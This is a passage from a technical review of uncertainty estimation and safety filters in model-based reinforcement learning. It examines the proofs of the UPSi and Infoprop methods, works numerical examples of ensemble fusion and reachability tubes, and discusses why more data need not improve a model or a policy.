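The guarantee holds for every ω between 0 and 1, but *State Estimation* (2026) notes that the results are pessimistic because the method cannot exploit any independence between the errors. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), ω is chosen to make the combined covariance small, for example by minimising the sum of its variances. With a single variable, minimising this sum would select the reading with the smallest stated variance. Infoprop and UPSi instead give every ensemble member equal weight.

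### Merging the ensemble's predictions

Let member e predict the mean mₑ and the noise covariance Σₑ. Infoprop and UPSi compute three quantities from them:

- **Fused noise:** Σ̄ = (average of Σₑ⁻¹)⁻¹
- **Fused mean:** m̄ = Σ̄ × (average of Σₑ⁻¹mₑ)
- **Epistemic variance:** U = average of (mₑ − m̄)(mₑ − m̄)ᵀ

With several state variables, UPSi's ratio of aleatoric to total variance becomes a *certainty score*, the average diagonal entry of Σ̄(Σ̄ + U)⁻¹. The threshold for the certain set is ξ.

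If two members have means 1.0 and 1.4 and noise variances 0.5 and 1.0, the fused noise variance is 0.667 and the fused mean is 1.133, as in the two-sensor example. The members' means differ from the fused mean by 0.133 and 0.267, so the epistemic variance is (0.018 + 0.071)/2 ≈ 0.044. The certainty score is 0.667/(0.667 + 0.044) ≈ 0.94.

If every member's noise estimate is conservative, so is the fused estimate. Suppose each member's estimate Σₑ satisfies Σₑ ⪰ Σ, where Σ is the true noise covariance. Inverting reverses the order, so Σₑ⁻¹ ⪯ Σ⁻¹. The average of these inverses is also at most Σ⁻¹, and inverting that average gives the fused estimate Σ̄ ⪰ Σ.

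This guarantee covers only the noise, unlike the guarantee for sensors, so UPSi also needs the mean assumption. If the true mean in the example were 3, the fused mean would be wrong by 1.87, even though the fused noise could still be conservative.

An overfitted member can do even more damage than in the earlier example. If the true variance is 1 and four members predict it correctly but the fifth predicts 0.01, the fused variance is 5/(4 + 100) ≈ 0.048, and the fifth member gets 96% of the weight in the fused mean. With one state variable, using the largest predicted variance would require only one member to be conservative instead of all five, but the predictions would often be wider than necessary.

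### Following the errors forward

UPSi plans a short sequence of actions and computes a *nominal trajectory*, the path that the fused mean predicts without noise. It surrounds each predicted state with an ellipsoid, and these ellipsoids form a *tube*. Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the tube contains every state the system could reach with noise allowed by the bound ‖W‖² ≤ ε.

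With one state variable, each ellipsoid is an interval around the nominal state. Its half-width r starts at zero, because the current state is known, and grows as follows:

next r = |F|r + √(εΣ̄) + k₁r²/2 + k₂√ε·r

The four terms account for different sources of deviation:

- F is the slope of the dynamics. It determines how much an existing deviation grows or shrinks in one step.
- √(εΣ̄) is the largest new disturbance that the noise can cause.
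- k₁ limits how fast the slope of the true dynamics can change. This term covers the error from treating a curved function as a straight line.
- k₂ limits how fast the noise scale can change. This term covers the possibility that the noise is stronger at the real state than at the nominal one.

Limits such as k₁ and k₂ are called *Lipschitz constants*. Suppose Σ̄ = 0.01, ε = 4, F = 1, k₁ = 0.5 and k₂ = 0.05. The half-width is 0.20 after one step, 0.43 after two and 0.72 after three. If there is a wall at position 1, the filter can approve the plan only if the nominal position after three steps is at most 0.28.

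UPSi's theory allows a feedback controller that steers the system back towards the nominal trajectory. If feedback reduces F to 0.5 and the two correction terms are negligible, the half-width grows from 0.20 to 0.30, then 0.35, and never exceeds 0.40. With several state variables, the sum of two ellipsoids is usually not an ellipsoid, so UPSi encloses it in a slightly larger one.

### Which step needs which assumption

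| Step in the proof | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The noise ellipsoid contains every possible disturbance | Noise assumption and a known noise bound ε |
| The nominal trajectory follows the true mean | Mean assumption |
| The ensemble's average slope equals the true slope | Mean assumption at neighbouring points too |
| The correction terms cover curvature and changing noise | Smooth dynamics and known k₁ and k₂ |
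| The new ellipsoid encloses all the deviations | Geometry only |
| The argument can be repeated at the next step | The whole tube lies in the certain set |

The constants ε, k₁ and k₂ must describe the real system, and the ensemble does not supply them. If an engineer underestimates any of them, the tube will be too small even if the noise and mean assumptions hold.

Read literally, the mean assumption does not quite justify the second step. It makes the members' plain average correct, but the nominal trajectory uses the fused mean, which gives more weight to members with small variances. In the two-member example, the plain average is 1.2 and the fused mean is 1.133. If the true mean is 1.2, as the assumption requires, the nominal trajectory is off by 0.067 after one step, and the tube has no term for this error. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe the fused mean as a close approximation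 but treat it as exact in the proof. Using the plain average for the nominal trajectory, as the proof already does for the slopes, would close this gap.

To keep the whole tube in the certain set, UPSi uses another Lipschitz constant, k₃, which limits how fast the certainty score can change. If the tube's half-width is r, the score can fall by at most k₃r between the nominal state and the edge, so the nominal score should be at least ξ + k₃r. But the printed condition requires a score of ξ only within a distance of k₃r, which is sufficient only if k₃ is at least 1. With k₃ = 0.1, r = 0.5 and ξ = 0.9, a nominal score of 0.905 can meet the printed condition although the score at the edge may be as low as 0.855. The nominal score should be at least 0.95. The condition is easy to correct, but doing so would make the usable region smaller.

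### From one safe plan to the next

A tube that stays within limits for ten steps does not guarantee safety after that. Each plan must therefore end in a *terminal set*, where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. UPSi starts with such a controller and uses the data it generates to train the first model and determine the first certain set. The filter can then expand the terminal set between episodes.

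Suppose the filter has a safe plan of N steps. It applies the first action, and by the tube theorem the new state lies in the predicted ellipsoid. The remaining N − 1 actions, adjusted by feedback, still lead to the terminal set, where the known controller supplies one more action. The filter therefore has another safe plan of N steps, and the argument repeats. Control engineers call this property *persistent feasibility*.

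Frauenknecht and colleagues need two further assumptions for this result. The terminal controller must stop the tube from growing too large, and a tube recomputed from the new state must be no wider than the corresponding part of the old one. The second assumption is plausible because observing the new state removes some uncertainty, but it could fail because the new nominal trajectory passes through slightly different states, where the estimated noise may be higher.

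The argument fails if the real state leaves the predicted ellipsoid even once, because the old plan no longer guarantees that a new one exists. Training on the cart and pole took 51,200 steps. If each step had a 99.99% chance of staying inside, the state would still leave the ellipsoid about five times on average.

### The certain set depends on the ensemble

The proof applies the noise and mean assumptions only inside the certain set, but the same ensemble determines that set. The theorem therefore shows that if a high score implies accurate predictions, the tube contains the real states. The proof is not circular, but it cannot provide evidence that this condition holds.

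As with the mean assumption, Frauenknecht and colleagues rely on sufficient model capacity. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) state the limitation more explicitly in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, writing that safety in the model transfers to the real system only insofar as the model is accurate throughout the certain set. They test this empirically.

The straight lines fitted to x² show how the condition can fail. At x = 1 their certainty ratio was 0.95, although their prediction was 0.67 too low. With their noise variance of 0.099 and ε = 2.41, a setting from the UPSi experiments, the first interval would extend 0.49 to either side of the prediction, so even the true mean would lie outside it.

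### Overestimating the noise loosens the certainty test

UPSi's score rises when the noise estimate rises. If both variances in the two-member example increase tenfold, to 5 and 10, the members' means and their disagreement stay the same, but the score rises from 0.94 to 0.99. A cautiously high noise estimate therefore makes the ensemble's prediction of the mean look more certain. This follows from the formula, not from the UPSi experiments.

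A threshold of 0.9 allows the epistemic variance to be up to one-ninth of the fused noise variance. The typical distance between the members' means and the fused mean can therefore reach 0.27 before the noise is inflated and 0.86 afterwards.

The inflated noise also widens the tube, which partly makes up for the looser test. In this example, each half-width grows by 1.77√ε in one step, which is enough to cover an error of 0.86 whenever ε is at least 1. The looser test is therefore dangerous only when the members' disagreement underestimates the true error. This happens when the members share an error, as the straight lines do.

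Infoprop measures certainty differently. It draws a next state from a randomly chosen member, then uses a Kalman update to estimate what the next state would have been without the model's error. With one state variable, the variance that remains after this update is

Σ̄U/(Σ̄ + U)

Infoprop converts this variance into *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Halving the standard deviation lowers the entropy by one bit. The table compares the two measures for three ensembles. In the third, four members each predict a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 1.0, and the fifth predicts a mean of 2.0 and a variance of 0.01.

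| Ensemble | Fused noise | Epistemic variance | UPSi's score (high = certain) | Infoprop's remaining variance (low = certain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two members | 0.667 | 0.044 | 0.94 | 0.042 |
| Same, noise ten times larger | 6.667 | 0.044 | 0.99 | 0.044 |
| One overconfident member | 0.048 | 0.740 | 0.06 | 0.045 |

Inflating the noise barely affects Infoprop's measure, but underestimating it can make the measure misleading. By this measure, the ensemble with an overconfident member looks almost as certain as the first ensemble, although its epistemic variance is 17 times as large. Filtering by UPSi's score would reject that ensemble immediately. A filter that required both tests would avoid both errors.

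Infoprop also sets its threshold relative to its own training data. After each retraining, Frauenknecht and colleagues compute the entropy for every recorded transition and use the 99th percentile for each state variable as the limit. About 99% of the recorded transitions therefore count as certain for any one variable, regardless of the model's accuracy. A second limit stops a rollout when its accumulated entropy exceeds 100 times the first percentile.

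### How well Infoprop works

The random-walk test described earlier is the most direct check of the noise and mean assumptions. Frauenknecht and colleagues also tested Infoprop in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, on robots with many more state variables. They trained an agent on Hopper, a one-legged robot, for 120,000 steps and compared Infoprop's rollouts with those of two earlier methods, MBPO and MACURA, which normally stop after about 10 steps. The Infoprop rollouts ran for up to 100 steps and stayed much closer to the distribution of real data.

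Across four simulated robots, with five random seeds each, agents trained with Infoprop matched or outperformed those trained with MACURA and clearly outperformed those trained with MBPO. They also outperformed agents trained with SAC, which has no dynamics model, while using a fraction of the data. Infoprop's rollouts were much longer than those of the earlier methods on every robot except Ant.

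These results suggest that separating noise from disagreement is useful in practice. But as evidence for the assumptions, they have the same weakness as the random-walk test, because they compare whole distributions, here for one state variable at a time.

On a simulated humanoid, Infoprop's performance became unstable late in training. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect the agent's *critic*, the network that estimates future reward, whose error peaked when performance dropped. The critic may have overfitted the data and lost its ability to learn from new data. They do not think the model was responsible, because its simulated data still matched the real data.

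They tested this explanation on Hopper by changing the percentile that determines the certain set. The strictest setting, the 97th percentile, gave the most accurate data but unstable learning. The loosest setting, the 99.99th, gave more stable learning than the usual 99th. Adding layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network at a similar scale, made learning stable even at the strictest setting. This supports their explanation and shows that a more accurate model does not guarantee a better policy.

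In *Learning to Race in Minutes*, Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe (2026) used Infoprop on a real robot, the Mini Wheelbot, which balances and drives on a single wheel at a time. They first recorded one minute of driving with an existing controller and a joystick. The learning agent completed its first lap after six minutes of real driving and reached its best performance after 11. It averaged 0.5 m/s, compared with 0.15 m/s for the existing controller, and learned to slip through fast corners in a controlled way.

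This is a strong demonstration of learning from little data, but it comes from a single training run on one track, and the existing controller was not designed for racing. Because the robot measures its state imperfectly, Subhasish and colleagues trained the model to predict the next state estimate from a short history of estimates and actions. The model therefore describes the robot and its state estimator together, whereas UPSi's theorem concerns the true state. The experiment had no safety filter, and crashing only reduced the reward.

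### Testing the tube and the filter

In the cart-and-pole test described earlier, UPSi's full tube contained all 100,000 simulated trajectories. For this test, Frauenknecht and colleagues assumed that ε, k₁ and k₂ were known and that the model stayed inside the certain set. All the trajectories began at the same state, and the nominal plan applied no force.

Random trajectories are a weak test of a worst-case claim. The experiment limited the noise to about 3.6 standard deviations per step. In a random walk with that limit, 15 disturbances of the maximum size in the same direction would move the state by about 55 standard deviations. The farthest of 100,000 random trajectories would typically move only about 17, so even a tube a third as wide as the theorem requires would probably contain all of them. The feedback controller in the actual experiment narrows this difference but does not remove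 it. A search for the most harmful sequence of disturbances would be a stronger test.

The researchers then used UPSi while agents learned three tasks: swinging up a pendulum, moving a cart while balancing its pole, and flying a drone to a target height. They ran each method with eight random seeds. For these experiments they simplified the filter, and they state that the simplifications break the formal guarantee:

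- They dropped the correction terms for curvature and changing noise.
- They added the variances of successive disturbances instead of their largest possible sizes. In a random walk, this makes the tube only a third as wide after nine steps.
- They required only the nominal trajectory, not the whole tube, to stay in the certain set.
- They used no feedback controller.
- They allowed the filter to violate its constraints at a high penalty when it found no other solution.

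If the filter still finds no plan, it continues with its last valid plan. Once that plan runs out, it applies the agent's own action unchanged.

The main comparison was with XMPSC, an earlier filter that also uses probabilistic ensembles but does not restrict plans to a certain set. UPSi substantially reduced constraint violations, especially on the cart and drone, and the agents earned about as much reward as without a filter. The table gives some of the settings and results, with ranges showing the lowest and highest values across seeds.

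| | Pendulum | Cart and pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty threshold ξ | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Probability level of the tube | 70% | 95% | 40% |
| Training steps without a valid plan, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| Training steps without a valid plan, XMPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| Actions changed in evaluation, UPSi | 11–52% | 46–96% | 81–100% |
| Actions changed in evaluation, XMPSC | 0–50% | 0–80% | 0–39% |
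| UPSi's computing time per plan | 0.04–0.10 s | 0.27–1.68 s | 10–26 s |

The drone's 40% probability level is the chance that all 12 state variables lie inside the ellipsoid together. For any single variable, such as the roll angle, the tube extends 3.2 standard deviations to each side and would contain about 99.9% of Gaussian outcomes. The pendulum's tube is less conservative despite its higher probability level, because it extends only 1.55 standard deviations and would contain about 88% of outcomes for a single variable.

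Frauenknecht and colleagues suggest that UPSi did better on the harder tasks because XMPSC has no protection against model exploitation. That is plausible, but UPSi also intervened much more often, and the two filters differ in more than the certainty test. The researchers also tuned UPSi's settings by grid search but ran XMPSC with the settings its developers had reported as best. Running UPSi with and without its certainty test, with everything else unchanged, would show how much of the improvement comes from that test. UPSi is also far too slow for a real drone.

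Dyna-SAuR, by Eisele and colleagues, instead learns its safety filter by trial and error inside the model. At each state, the filter divides the possible actions into acceptable and unacceptable, and replaces an unacceptable action with the nearest acceptable one. During training, the filter receives a reward for every step that stays both safe and inside the certain set, and a large penalty for any step that fails either condition. It must pass a test in the model before the agent can use it in the real environment.

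Dyna-SAuR reduced failures during training by at least two orders of magnitude compared with established safe-learning methods, in tasks with a cart and pole that had to reach a goal and with Walker, a simulated two-legged robot. It also extends ensemble-based filters to a walking robot. But Frauenknecht and colleagues acknowledge that Dyna-SAuR provides no rigorous guarantee, because it learns the filter from sampled trajectories. Eisele and colleagues also allow unbounded noise, so they aim only for a high probability of safety over a limited time.

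## When more episodes improve the model and the policy

UPSi assumes that the noise estimate tightens and the certain set grows with every episode. The common expectation that a system improves as it learns combines three separate claims, and each can be true without the one after it: the model's stated uncertainty shrinks, its error falls, and the policy earns a higher return.

As data accumulate, the disagreement at x = 1 among the straight lines fitted to x², and so the estimated uncertainty, goes to zero, but their error there stays at 0.67. A more accurate model can also lead to a worse policy. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions whose true values are 10 and 9. An early model estimates them at 12 and 8, so the agent picks the better action. A retrained model estimates them at 9.4 and 9.5. Its errors are 0.6 and 0.5 instead of 2 and 1, but the agent now picks the worse action.

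### Gaussian processes with fixed settings

Uncertainty provably shrinks in a Gaussian process whose kernel and noise variance λ stay fixed. Let uₙ²(x) be the posterior variance at x after n measurements, and cₙ(x,x⁺) the posterior covariance between the function's values at x and at a new input x⁺. Measuring the function at x⁺ changes the variance at x to

uₙ₊₁²(x) = uₙ²(x) − cₙ(x,x⁺)²/(uₙ²(x⁺) + λ)

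The subtracted term is a square divided by a positive number, so the variance cannot rise anywhere, whatever the measured value. In the earlier example, with one measurement at 0, a length-scale of 0.5 and a noise variance of 0.01, the posterior standard deviation at 0.2 was 0.40. A second measurement at 0.4 reduces it to 0.14.

Such a model satisfies both parts of the improvement assumption if λ is at least as large as the true noise variance everywhere. Its noise estimate never changes, which the assumption allows. Its certainty ratio λ/(λ + uₙ²) never falls, so no state or action leaves the certain set. The model can still be inaccurate, because the variance uₙ² falls just the same when the true function changes faster than the kernel allows.

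Proofs that assume a calibrated model use an interval of half-width βₙuₙ, which can widen because βₙ can rise even though uₙ cannot. In the earlier calculation, βₙ was about 4.8 with an information gain of 10. If new measurements raise the gain to 11, βₙ rises by about 2%, and so does the interval's width at any input too far away for those measurements to affect uₙ.

### Refitted kernels and retrained networks

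Engineers usually re-estimate the kernel as data arrive, which removes the guarantee that uncertainty never rises. Suppose the second measurement differs so much from the first that the estimated length-scale drops from 0.5 to 0.2. The standard deviation at input 0.2 then rises from 0.40 to 0.60, whereas it would have fallen to 0.14 if the length-scale had stayed at 0.5. The increase corrects the model's earlier overconfidence, and a rule that uncertainty must never rise would have prevented it.

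Retrained neural networks have no update formula. Suppose extra data halve the underlying variance of the members' predictions at some state. If an engineer trains five new members from scratch, and their predictions are independent Gaussian draws, the measured disagreement still has a 26% chance of rising. If the underlying variance falls by only 10%, the chance is 46%. Continuing training from the old weights makes successive ensembles more alike, so such increases are less likely. But the improvement assumption must hold at every point of the certain set in every episode, so even rare increases violate it.

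### Confidence sets that can only shrink

Some methods guarantee shrinking uncertainty by keeping, after each update, only the values that lie in both the old confidence set and the new one. *Set-membership estimation* is the simplest version. Suppose s′ = θs + w, where θ is unknown and the disturbance w is always between −0.1 and 0.1. If s = 1 leads to s′ = 0.62, θ must lie between 0.52 and 0.72. If another step from s = 1 leads to 0.55, θ must also lie between 0.45 and 0.65, which leaves the range from 0.52 to 0.65.

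Didier, Wabersich and Zeilinger used this method in 2021 in a safety filter for linear systems with bounded disturbances. Frauenknecht and colleagues cite that paper when they call monotonic improvement common in episodic methods. But Didier and colleagues obtained this property by intersecting sets, given a known bound on the disturbances and an initial set that contains the true parameters. UPSi retrains an ensemble without intersecting sets, so the citation does not support its assumption of monotonic improvement.

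SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, applies the same idea to Gaussian processes. The algorithm tunes a system's settings and tries only those it can show to be safe. At each setting, it intersects the latest confidence interval for the safety measure with all the earlier ones. The lower end of the resulting interval therefore never falls, so a setting certified as safe stays certified. Intersecting the intervals also keeps the result from widening as βₙ grows.

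In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) intersect whole sets of dynamics models. After each episode, a model counts as plausible if it lies within βₙuₙ of the latest mean prediction and of all the earlier ones. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy already known to be safe and estimates how much unsafe behaviour that policy could still produce under the worst plausible model. This worst-case estimate cannot rise, because the set of plausible models never grows.

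While the agent explores, SOOPER adds the cost so far to the estimated cost of taking the next action and then following the cautious policy. Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has already incurred 4. It may take an action with an estimated further cost of 5, but if the estimate is 7, the cautious policy takes over.

Finding the worst plausible model is intractable, so Wendl and colleagues use the latest mean prediction instead and add a penalty for uncertainty to the cost. The resulting cost estimate can rise after retraining, because retraining changes the mean prediction as well as the uncertainty. This does not affect their safety guarantee, which requires the estimate to be high enough in each episode, not to fall from one episode to the next.

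With intersection, one early error can permanently exclude the true value. Suppose θ is 0.6 and the first disturbance is 0.15, outside the assumed bound. The first outcome is then 0.75, which gives a range from 0.65 to 0.85. Two ordinary outcomes of 0.62 and 0.57 narrow this range to between 0.65 and 0.67, so the estimate looks very precise but excludes the true value. If the next outcome is 0.54, no value of θ remains, and the engineer at least learns that an assumption has failed.

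Proofs that intersect sets therefore require every set to contain the truth. If each of 1,000 sets independently had a 99.9% chance of containing it, the chance that all of them did would be only 37%. Chowdhury and Gopalan's formula for βₙ covers every n at once, which avoids this problem as long as the kernel and the bounds in the formula are right.

### An unbiased noise estimate cannot always fall

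The part of the improvement assumption about process noise conflicts with ordinary statistics, because a noise estimate that is unbiased after every episode and never rises can never change. Let vⱼ be the estimate after episode j. If it is always unbiased, then E[vⱼ] = σ² for every j, so the difference vⱼ − vⱼ₊₁ has an expected value of σ² − σ² = 0. If the estimate also never rises, this difference is never negative, and a quantity that is never negative can have an expected value of zero only if it is zero with probability one.

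The noise estimate can tighten only if it starts too high on average and the excess shrinks without the estimate ever rising. Standard estimators do not meet these conditions. If the usual unbiased estimate has 40 degrees of freedom, doubling the data raises it half the time. Multiplying the first estimate by 1.51 and the second by 1.32 makes each conservative with 95% probability, but still leaves about a 22% chance of a rise.

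An engineer could build an estimate that never rises by taking the lowest upper limit calculated so far. This is intersection again, so a single limit that is too low makes the estimate too low permanently. With neural networks, this would also require storing every past ensemble and evaluating all of them at every state.

The two halves of the improvement assumption also conflict. UPSi's certainty score increases with the noise estimate, so tightening that estimate lowers the score unless disagreement falls at least as fast. In the earlier two-member example, the score was 0.94 with a noise variance of 0.667. If the noise estimate falls to 0.3 and the disagreement stays the same, the score drops to 0.87, and with a threshold of 0.9 the state leaves the certain set. A high initial variance makes this more likely because the noise estimate has further to fall.

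### What UPSi's growing terminal set relies on

UPSi uses the improvement assumption to enlarge its terminal set, where every plan must end. With the initial set alone, the agent can only visit states from which it can return to that set within one planning horizon. After each episode, Frauenknecht and colleagues add to the set the whole tube of every plan that met all the constraints. From any state in such a tube, the rest of the plan leads to the old terminal set. Later plans can then end in the tube, so the agent can explore further from where it began.

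For this to work, a plan that was valid under the old model must also be valid under the new one. The improvement assumption ensures this because a lower noise estimate narrows the tube, and a larger certain set still contains it. Suppose the old terminal set runs from −1 to 1, a three-step plan has a nominal endpoint of 0.35, and each step adds 0.20 to the tube's half-width. Ignoring the correction terms, the tube ends between −0.25 and 0.95, so the plan is valid. If retraining raises the estimated noise standard deviation by 20%, the half-width grows from 0.60 to 0.72 and the upper end rises to 1.07. The filter would now reject the plan because the new tube extends past the terminal set, even though the set still contains the old tube.

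Whether this is dangerous depends on which noise estimate was right. If the old tube contained every possible outcome, the old plan is still safe, because retraining a model does not change the physical system, and a filter that had stored the plan could still use it. If the old estimate was too low, the plan may never have been safe. UPSi's expansion rule only adds states, so any states it added by mistake stay in the terminal set, and later plans rely on them.

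The UPSi experiments use a heuristic instead of this rule. The filter stores the starting states from which it found a plan with little or no constraint violation, and discards those too close to the point where an episode was cut short. It then removes outliers using each state's ten nearest neighbours and encloses the rest in a convex polytope or an ellipsoid. A convex region contains every point between its members, so if a car can safely approach a wall while turning left or while turning right, the region will also include approaching the wall head-on.

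Frauenknecht and colleagues write that the expansion must remain highly conservative and that engineers need to verify this manually. They also stopped using the initial controller as the fallback when the filter finds no plan, because that controller may not work everywhere in the enlarged set. Dropping this fallback removes the step that the proof of persistent feasibility depends on.

### More data can make a model less accurate

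Loog, Viering and Mey proved in 2019 that adding data can raise the expected error of standard learning methods, including least squares, however much data there already is. For example, an engineer might fit y = cx to a system in which y is always 1. In 9,999 of 10,000 cases, x is 0.1 and c = 10 fits exactly. In the remaining case, x is 1 and c = 1 fits exactly.

With a single measurement, c is almost always 10, and the expected squared error is 0.0082. With 100 measurements, there is a 1% chance that the rare case is among them. If it is, it pulls c down to about 5.5, because least squares weights each point by x² and the rare point counts as much as 100 common ones. The model is then badly wrong about almost every future case. The expected squared error with 100 measurements is therefore 0.0101, 23% higher than with one. With unlimited data, it falls to 0.0080. Dynamics data could have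 the same structure if a robot makes thousands of gentle movements and one violent one.

Nakkiran showed in the same year that more data can also hurt a model that, unlike the one in this example, can represent the truth. One such model is a linear regression with 100 unknown coefficients and independent Gaussian inputs. When there are fewer measurements than coefficients, many solutions fit the data exactly, and the method picks the one with the smallest coefficients. The table gives the expected squared error of the predicted mean when the squares of the true coefficients add up to 1 and the noise variance is 0.25.

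| Measurements | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.76 |
| 90 | 2.60 |
| 110 | 2.78 |
| 200 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |

When there are about as many measurements as coefficients, the model has just enough coefficients to pass through every noisy point, and they usually have to be very large to do so. Nakkiran and colleagues showed in 2020 that a well-tuned penalty on large coefficients removes the peak in test error in this setting.

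If the prior is right, the average error falls as uncertainty shrinks, because the posterior variance matches the average squared error and new data cannot raise that average. This also explains why a well-tuned penalty works, since penalising large coefficients has the same effect as a Gaussian prior centred on zero.

Researchers have also found ways to prevent the error from rising. Viering, Mey and Loog proposed keeping the old model unless the new one does better on held-out data by more than chance would explain. In 2022, Bousquet and colleagues proved that any classification method can be converted into one with similar accuracy whose expected error never rises.

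Such results are harder to apply to dynamics models because the theorems assume that every data point comes from one fixed distribution, whereas a learning agent visits different states as its policy changes. The theorems also concern the average error, so a new model that passes the held-out test can still be worse than the old one in part of the certain set.

### Overfitting to early data

When an agent retrains its model after every few episodes, the earliest data have the most influence. If it retrains on all the data so far after each of 20 batches, it uses the first batch in 20 rounds of training and the last in only one. Ash and Adams found in 2020 that image classifiers trained in stages, each continuing from the previous weights, often generalised worse than classifiers trained from scratch on the same data. Both kinds of classifier had similar final training losses, so the training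 loss would not have revealed the problem.

Qiao and colleagues described a similar effect in dynamics models in 2023, under the name *primacy bias*. Their remedy for this early overfitting is to reset the model's weights periodically, which improved results in two established algorithms. A reset also discards the model's uncertainty estimates, which makes it less plausible that these estimates improve steadily.

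Frauenknecht and colleagues attribute Infoprop's shrinking rollouts on Ant to primacy bias as well. That is plausible, but rollouts can also get shorter when the model improves, because retraining changes Infoprop's limit on accumulated entropy. This limit is 100 times the first percentile of entropy on recorded transitions. If that percentile is 2 bits, the limit is 200 bits, and rollouts can last 50 steps when a typical simulated step adds 4 bits. If the model then becomes one bit more certain everywhere, the limit falls to 100 bits and a typical step adds 3, so rollouts can last only 33 steps.

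*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, argued against assuming steady improvement. It introduced MACURA, one of the methods later compared with Infoprop, and criticised MBPO, which lengthens its rollouts on a fixed schedule and so treats the model as accurate everywhere after enough training. The paper calls the assumption of uniform accuracy a fallacy that breaks down "at the latest when extrapolating". UPSi's assumption is narrower, applying only inside the certain set, but it still requires uniform improvement there.

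MACURA ends a rollout when disagreement between ensemble members exceeds a limit. To set the limit, it takes the 95th percentile of disagreement after the first step of each round of rollouts, averages this over all rounds so far, and multiplies the average by a factor the engineer chooses. On a simulated humanoid, the limit started high and fell during training. Frauenknecht and colleagues explain that rough data are good enough to learn a first policy, but refining it takes more precise data.

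They also tried two fixed limits on the humanoid. Both destabilised learning, at different stages of training, because the agent exploited the model's errors. These failures matter for the improvement assumption because the certain set is likely to keep growing only if the limit that defines it stays fixed. If the limit tightens as the model improves, the set can stay the same size or shrink even while learning goes well. UPSi keeps its threshold fixed, but its researchers tested it on simpler systems than the humanoid.

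### How much a policy can safely change

Proofs that changing a policy raises its return go back to Kakade and Langford, who asked in 2002 how far an agent can change its policy and still be sure of an improvement. The *advantage* of an action is how much more return it brings than the policy's average choice in the same state. The gain from a new policy equals the sum of the discounted advantages of its actions, measured against the old policy, over the states the new policy visits. But the agent has data only from the states the old policy visited.

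Kakade and Langford therefore followed the new policy with a small probability α at each step and the old policy otherwise. The predicted gain is proportional to α, while the error from using the states the old policy visits is proportional to α². If the predicted gain is positive, a small enough α guarantees a real improvement.

Schulman and colleagues extended this in 2015 to any change of policy, in the theory behind an algorithm called TRPO. They measure changes by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Let α be the largest such distance between the old policy π and the new policy π′ in any state. Then

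η(π′) ≥ L(π′) − 4Aγα²/(1 − γ)²

Here L(π′) is the return predicted from the old policy's states, A is the largest advantage in absolute value, and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, A = 1 and α = 0.01, the penalty is 3.96, but the predicted gain can be at most 2. The formula guarantees an improvement only if α is below about 0.005. TRPO replaces the theoretical penalty with a limit on the average change in the policy, because the penalty would allow only tiny steps.

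### Bounds for learned models

Luo and colleagues adapted this reasoning to learned models in 2018. They take the return that the model predicts and subtract a penalty for the mismatch between the model and the real system, which gives a lower bound on the policy's real return. They then choose the policy and the model together to maximize this bound.

One option is to keep the old policy and choose the real system as the model. The penalty is then zero, so the score equals the old policy's real return. The chosen policy and model must score at least as high. Since their score never exceeds the new policy's real return, the new policy's real return cannot be lower than the old policy's.

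As with intersected sets, the return cannot fall because the old solution remains available. The argument requires the model family to contain the real system, the penalty to be correct for every policy close to the old one, and the search to find the best combination. Neural network training does not guarantee any of these.

Janner and colleagues, who developed MBPO, published a more explicit bound in 2019:

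η(π) ≥ η̂(π) − 2γr(dₘ + 2dₚ)/(1 − γ)² − 4rdₚ/(1 − γ)

Here r is the largest reward, dₘ is the model's error, and dₚ is the change in the policy since the agent collected its data, with both dₘ and dₚ measured as total variation distances. With γ = 0.99, r = 1, dₘ = 0.01 and an unchanged policy, the penalty is 198. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. To bring the penalty down to 10, dₘ would have to be about 0.0005.

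An error of 0.01 is very small. If the noise is Gaussian and the model has the right variance, a predicted mean that is off by 2.5% of the noise's standard deviation is enough to produce it. An agent also has to change its policy to improve it, and if dₚ is 0.01 as well, the penalty rises to 598.

Some of this pessimism comes from approximations in the proof, but a small error can have a large effect. Suppose that at each step a robot earns a reward of 1 if it is upright and has a 1% chance of falling, after which it earns nothing. A model that never predicts a fall has an error of 0.01, but it predicts a return of 100 when the real return is about 50.

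Janner and colleagues acknowledged that their basic analysis favoured real data over model-generated data. To justify short rollouts, they measured how well the model generalised to new policies and added this estimate to the analysis. This made the theory more realistic, but the result then depended on a measurement from particular tasks.

### A bound inside a trusted region

The inequality η(π) ≥ η̂(π) − C, from the first section, is MACURA's version of these bounds. Frauenknecht and colleagues compare rollouts in the model with rollouts in the real system from the same recorded starting states. Both stop before either of them leaves a trusted region. If Δ is the largest total variation distance between the predicted and real next-state distributions in that region, and T is the last step before the stop,

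C = 2r × (sum over t from 0 to T of γᵗ(t + 1)Δ)

The factor t + 1 appears because the two rollouts can drift further apart at every step. For ten-step rollouts with γ = 0.99, r = 1 and Δ = 0.01, C is about 1.0, while the highest possible return is about 9.6. The bound is therefore informative, unlike the penalty of 198, which exceeds the maximum return of 100. Most of the difference comes from stopping after ten steps, since C approaches 200 as T grows.

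The result also covers only part of the task, because both returns count only the rewards before the stop. A policy could satisfy the bound by earning more in ten steps, yet earn much less afterwards. MACURA's critic estimates those later rewards, but the theorem does not cover the critic's errors.

According to Frauenknecht and colleagues, a policy that improves by more than C in the model is guaranteed to improve in reality. This holds if the agent compares the new policy's predicted return with the old policy's real return. If it uses predictions for both, it needs a gain of 2C, because the model may underestimate the old policy by C and overestimate the new one by C.

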